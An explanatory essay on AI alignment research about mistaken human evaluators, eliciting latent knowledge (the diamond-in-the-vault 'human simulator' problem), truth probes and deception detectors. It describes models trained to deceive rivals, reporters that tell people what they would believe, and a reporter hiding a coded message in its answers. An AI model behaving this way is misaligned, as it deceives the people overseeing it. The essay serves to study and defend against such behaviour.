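In practice, developers don't know the evaluator's list of features. Lang and Forré show that developers can use a different belief model if it *covers* hers, meaning that for any worths she gives her features, some worths in the substitute produce the same true values and the same feedback. If the substitute is also complete, any worths in it that reproduce her feedback give the true values.

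Suppose the evaluator cares only whether the hand grasps the ball, and the substitute for her model has separate features for fingertip and whole-hand grasps. The substitute covers her model because the developers can give both features a worth of 10. But a more detailed substitute can require more varied evidence. In her own model, feedback on a single grasp of any kind is enough to determine what a grasp is worth. If she has seen only fingertip grasps, her feedback doesn't determine the worth of a whole-hand grasp in the substitute.

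Lang and Forré propose taking the substitute from a foundation model, a large general-purpose system such as a language model. Its activations may already contain the features people care about, along with many others. The proposal has three steps:

1. Give the foundation model what the evaluator saw, in a way that makes it interpret the scene as she would, and record its activations.
2. Train a linear probe to predict her feedback from those activations. The probe's weights serve as the worths.
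3. Give the foundation model a full record of what happened, and apply the same probe to its new activations to estimate the true value.

For the hovering hand, the activations should represent a grasp in the first step and the hand's real position in the third. A probe that had learned to score grasping highly would then give hovering a low score.

Lang and Forré call the first step the most speculative part of their proposal, which they haven't tested. If the evaluator's only problem is that she didn't see something, developers can withhold the same information from the foundation model. If she saw everything but didn't understand it, they need the model to have the same gaps in understanding. For this, Lang and Forré suggest a prompt such as "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator", further training, or an earlier and less capable version of the same model.

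Each of these could fail. A prompt might change the model's answers without changing the activations the probe reads, a risk Lang and Forré acknowledge. An earlier version of the model will have blind spots, but they may not match the evaluator's. The earlier version may also represent a grasp in different directions from the later one, in which case the same probe wouldn't work on both. Llama's labels differed in a similar way between the restaurant and barista stories.

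### When the belief model is wrong

The clip with the shadow shows how a wrong model of the evaluator's beliefs can do harm. The hand has grasped the ball gently, but the evaluator gives −10 because she thinks the ball is cracked. If the developers assume she saw an ordinary grasp, they will conclude that she dislikes grasping. Their correction will then lead the system to learn something false from a mistake that would otherwise have been harmless.

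Smaller errors usually matter less. For the version with a belief matrix, Lang and colleagues prove that small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, as long as the feedback would otherwise determine those values. But how small depends on how strongly the feedback reflects each thing the evaluator cares about. Suppose grasping is worth 10 and the developers slightly underestimate how far she believed the ball was damaged:

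| Her actual degree of belief in damage | Her feedback | Degree the developers assume | Worth of damage they infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −6 | 0.79 | −20.3 |
| 0.02 | 9.6 | 0.01 | −40 |

The developers are off by 0.01 in both rows. The error hardly matters when she strongly believes the ball is damaged, but it doubles the estimate when she has only a faint suspicion. The correction is therefore least reliable for problems that evaluators rarely notice, where it is most needed.

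Developers also can't tell from feedback alone which belief model is right, just as no one could tell from the flatmate's walk alone what she believed. An evaluator who values hovering would approve of the hovering hand too. Lang and Forré point out that a belief model with a single feature, "goodness", can fit any feedback. Such a model is useless, because developers would already need to know the values they are trying to learn in order to specify how much goodness each outcome really has. A belief model helps only if it is easier to find out what the evaluator believes than what she wants.

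Developers can sometimes work out what an evaluator believes. They know where the camera was, so they can tell that she couldn't see the gap between the hand and the ball. They could also ask her to describe what happened when she gives her rating. It is much harder to work out what she believes when she has all the information but doesn't understand it. If developers knew which security holes she overlooks, they could point them out to her, but nobody could list what she overlooks in work that no human can check. The foundation-model proposal is meant for this situation, where people would also find it hardest to tell whether the model had imitated the evaluator correctly.

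Lang and colleagues mention two ways to rely less on a belief model. Developers could combine cheap feedback with a smaller number of expensive evaluations in which people see everything. Or the evaluator could ask the system what it did before she rates it. Nobody would then need to model her mistakes, provided the system reports what actually happened. A human simulator would instead tell her what she would have believed anyway.

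## Does a system's answer report the facts or what people would believe?

An evaluator who asks a system what it did needs an answer based on the system's world model, not on its prediction of what she would believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of training a system to answer this way even when nobody can check the answer.

### The diamond in the vault

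In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out actions whose footage looks good to them. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one that ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal could look as good as one that keeps the real diamond safe.

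To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to work out that the robber will leave a fake. The developers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly when people can't tell.

Two different reporters would perform perfectly in training. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts that location into words. A human simulator infers what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude and reports that conclusion.

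| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people give the right answer in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber walks off with it | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A robber takes it and holds up a photograph of it, but the edge shows | A photograph | No | No | Yes |
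| A robber leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes | No |
| Someone hacks the camera but takes nothing | An empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |

The reporters disagree only in the last two cases, where the footage fools people.

Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that people make no mistakes in the training answers. If people do, training favours the human simulator, which reports what people would believe, over the direct translator, which reports the facts. Suppose people answer 10,000 questions and get 1% of them wrong. A perfect direct translator would differ from the training answers on 100 questions, while a perfect human simulator would match them all. Training would therefore score the direct translator lower, even though it is more truthful.

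### Better training answers

Developers could try to include cases where the footage fools people but somebody knows what happened. For example, one developer could operate the vault herself, secretly tamper with the camera, and supply the correct answer. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong.

The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a much more careful viewer. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and the developer exploits one that the ordinary viewer happens not to consider. A reporter that checks all hundred will catch the developer every time. But it will miss a robbery that exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows, even if the predictor has learned that fact. Giving people AI assistants would help them notice more, but the reporter could still fail wherever the predictor has learned something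 that they and their assistants haven't.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The model might still learn only what the most careful human would say.

### Penalties and their counterexamples

Developers could also penalise some feature that the human simulator has and the direct translator lacks. Training would then minimise:

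loss = wrong answers + λ × C

Here C measures the feature and λ sets how much it counts. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, training favors the one with the smaller C.

One candidate for C is complexity. A human simulator has to model how people reason about the world, whereas a direct translator only has to record how the predictor represents each human concept. But the translator can become more complex as the predictor does, while the simulator's complexity depends only on people. If the predictor represents the vault as atoms or fields, picking out "the diamond" could take more instructions than describing a human viewer.

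A penalty on computation time has a similar problem. The human simulator has to reason through the footage to answer each question, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. With a large enough predictor, though, looking something up could mean combining a vast number of activations, and simulating human reasoning about the footage might take less computation. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging, because the translator might have a lasting advantage if the training questions required hard enough reasoning.

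*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising reporters that depend on variables the predictor computes late. The predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it works out the footage, so a direct translator can answer early, while a human simulator needs the footage. The penalty fails if a robber first rigs the camera to always show the diamond and only later decides whether to steal it, because what people will believe is then settled before what is true. A reporter that says "yes" as soon as it can tell either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so finishes sooner than a direct translator, and it says "yes" whatever the robber does.

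In 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where the three researchers had written their report, offered prizes for better ideas. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes. The table describes three of the main types:

| Proposal | Why it might work | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's activations | When the footage is the same, a human simulator gives the same answer whatever happened | The reporter uses the activations to choose at random among the situations that fit the footage |
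| Penalise sudden changes in the answers | If robbers put up a screen faster and faster, a simulator's answer flips once the camera misses it | Very similar activations may represent very different situations, as when two sentences differ only by the word "not" |
| Reward answers that help another AI system with a task | True answers contain useful information | The reporter hides a code in its answers to questions that people can't check |

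None of this shows that training is likely to produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want a method that would work even for systems far more capable than people. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that such a method is possible at perhaps 50%.

### A reporter without a model of human minds

Several contest entrants proposed training a reporter that is useless for predicting people. Developers could train a second network to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, and penalise the reporter whenever the second network succeeds. A human simulator should do badly on this test because it has to work out what a viewer would think.

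The Alignment Research Center replies that a reporter could do the same reasoning in a scrambled form that the second network can't use. Scrambling adds complexity, but if simulating people is much simpler than translating the predictor's concepts, a scrambled simulator will still be simpler than a direct translator.

The proposal would also have a drawback if it worked. To answer a question, the reporter has to know what people mean by it. If a robber cuts the diamond in two and leaves one piece, whether "the diamond" is still in the vault depends on how people use the words. Christiano and colleagues would count a system as understanding a question if it could predict how people would answer it in almost any hypothetical case. But a reporter that can do this already has much of what it needs to simulate people.

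Removing the model of human minds from the whole system would do even more damage. A vault system that can't predict what burglars believe will be worse at stopping them, and an assistant that can't represent its user's beliefs can't explain what she has misunderstood.

### Answering from the wrong model

A human simulator is dangerous in this way only if the system has both a world model and a belief model. If the predictor failed to predict that the robber would leave a fake, "yes" would simply be an error, and no reporter could do better. If the system couldn't predict what a viewer would conclude, it couldn't give her conclusion as its answer. The problem arises when the system can predict both and training leads it to answer questions about the diamond from its model of the viewer. A language model with separate routers for belief and fact, for example, could answer from either.

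The belief model can be very crude, though. The rule "say yes if there is a diamond on the screen" usually gives the viewer's answer without representing her as having beliefs. A system could therefore answer like a human simulator even if it could not pass a false-belief test. And a system that tracks people's beliefs very well could still answer from its world model.

### Is the truth simpler to report?

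Some people expect this problem to be easy in practice, because the predictor has to represent the facts anyway and the most natural reporter may be one that simply states them. A reporter that copied human errors would also have to learn which tricks people notice and which they fall for.

This is plausible for a system whose concepts are close to human ones, as a language model's may be after training on so much human writing. But the model also learns from that writing what people tend to get wrong, so it wouldn't have to build a human simulator from scratch. The human error in the vault is also easy to describe, since people believe what is on the screen. Which reporter is simpler probably depends on the system and the kind of error, so arguments about simplicity can't settle the question without experiments.

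### Truth probes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a small version of the problem by training 96 language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In one set of questions, Bob thinks any city east of Greenwich is in the northern hemisphere, so the model should say yes when asked whether Bob thinks Sydney is in the northern hemisphere.

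The researchers trained probes on easy questions about Alice and tested them on hard questions about Bob. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On average, probes that had learned Bob's mistakes scored 0.53, and probes trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method for transferring a probe from Alice to Bob scored 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. On the hemisphere questions, it covered 92% of the distance.

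The models therefore still represented the facts while answering with Bob's mistakes, and probes trained without Bob's examples could usually recover those facts. But the labels used to train the probes matched both the truth and the model's output. Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the output. Bob's mistakes were also simpler than a real evaluator's and were signalled by his name in the prompt.

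*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how misleading this ambiguity can be. In a game, the prompt gives a language model a secret number, 0 or 1, which the model should reveal to an ally and misreport to a rival. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it gave every rival the wrong number in the tests. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 at identifying the true number in conversations with rivals.

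A score that low means that the probe was almost always exactly backwards, so it doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. In conversations with allies, the true number and the expected answer are the same, so training on them couldn't determine which one the probe would follow. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true number as the label, scored 1.000.

Another pair of results closely resembles the vault problem. Jayabahu trained two probes on Llama 3.1 8B using different prompts. Both were perfectly accurate in conversations with allies, but in the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

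Training a probe on cases where the truth and the expected answer differ solves the problem in the game, because the researcher always knows the secret number. In the vault, developers would need cases where the footage fools people but somebody knows what happened, and they can't stage a trick that no human understands. The probe may also have been reading a copy of the number from the prompt. When the model had to infer the number, none of the versions Jayabahu tested reliably deceived rivals.

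### Looking for the truth without labels

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a method that doesn't need correct answers from people, which would be very useful when people can't supply them. It searches a language model's activations for a direction that gives a statement and its negation confident, opposite scores. The truth has this property, but so do the beliefs of anyone with definite, consistent opinions. The method might therefore find what a particular person believes rather than what is true.

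In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues showed that the method can sort statements by whether a character in the prompt agrees with them. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods, including probes trained on easy questions with known answers. The task was to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from two options. When the researchers added to the prompt that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation instead changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points.

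Canavan and colleagues also asked which political statements were factually correct, and almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed on questions people can't answer, because nobody would have correct answers to compare the results with.

Some evidence suggests that models represent whether a statement is true differently from whether people believe it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), researchers trained a probe to distinguish falsehods that people believed in a past era from other falsehoods. This probe's direction was almost unrelated to that of a probe for truth. However, the researchers caution that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. That would be a serious weakness here, since widely shared false beliefs often sound likely.

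A probe's reading can also change during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers and left the probe unchanged while the user replied. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. Developers therefore can't assume that a truth probe reads a record of the facts that is unaffected by what people tell the model.

### Why deception detectors are hard to evaluate

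Some researchers want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples they would need to test such a detector. Labelling an example as deceptive or honest requires knowing what the system believes and intends.

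Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a misleading answer might be only a habit, like the robot's learned habit of hiding Olivia's laptop. The mistakes that some models make whenever they see Bob's name could also be only a habit.

The model might also be writing fiction. In one honesty test, the model plays a Secret Service agent, and the President asks it whether some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its posture and steady gaze, as if it were writing a story. Another possibility is that the prompt changes what the model takes to be true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. With the prompts from the honesty test, telling it to stop role-playing was almost always enough.

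One possible solution is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the answer it consistently gives as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. This works for role-play, because researchers can compare the character's answers with the assistant's. It wouldn't detect a human simulator, which would consistently give the viewer's answer even with no incentive to lie. The viewer's mistake would then count as the model's own belief.

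A detector of deceptive intent might miss a human simulator too, since the simulator may have learned only to answer as people do, with no intent to deceive. Christiano and colleagues avoid the question of intent by asking about the diamond, but they still need evidence that the predictor has inferred what happened to it. They think the predictor is most likely to have done so when the system correctly predicts the observable effects of a theft but denies that the theft took place.
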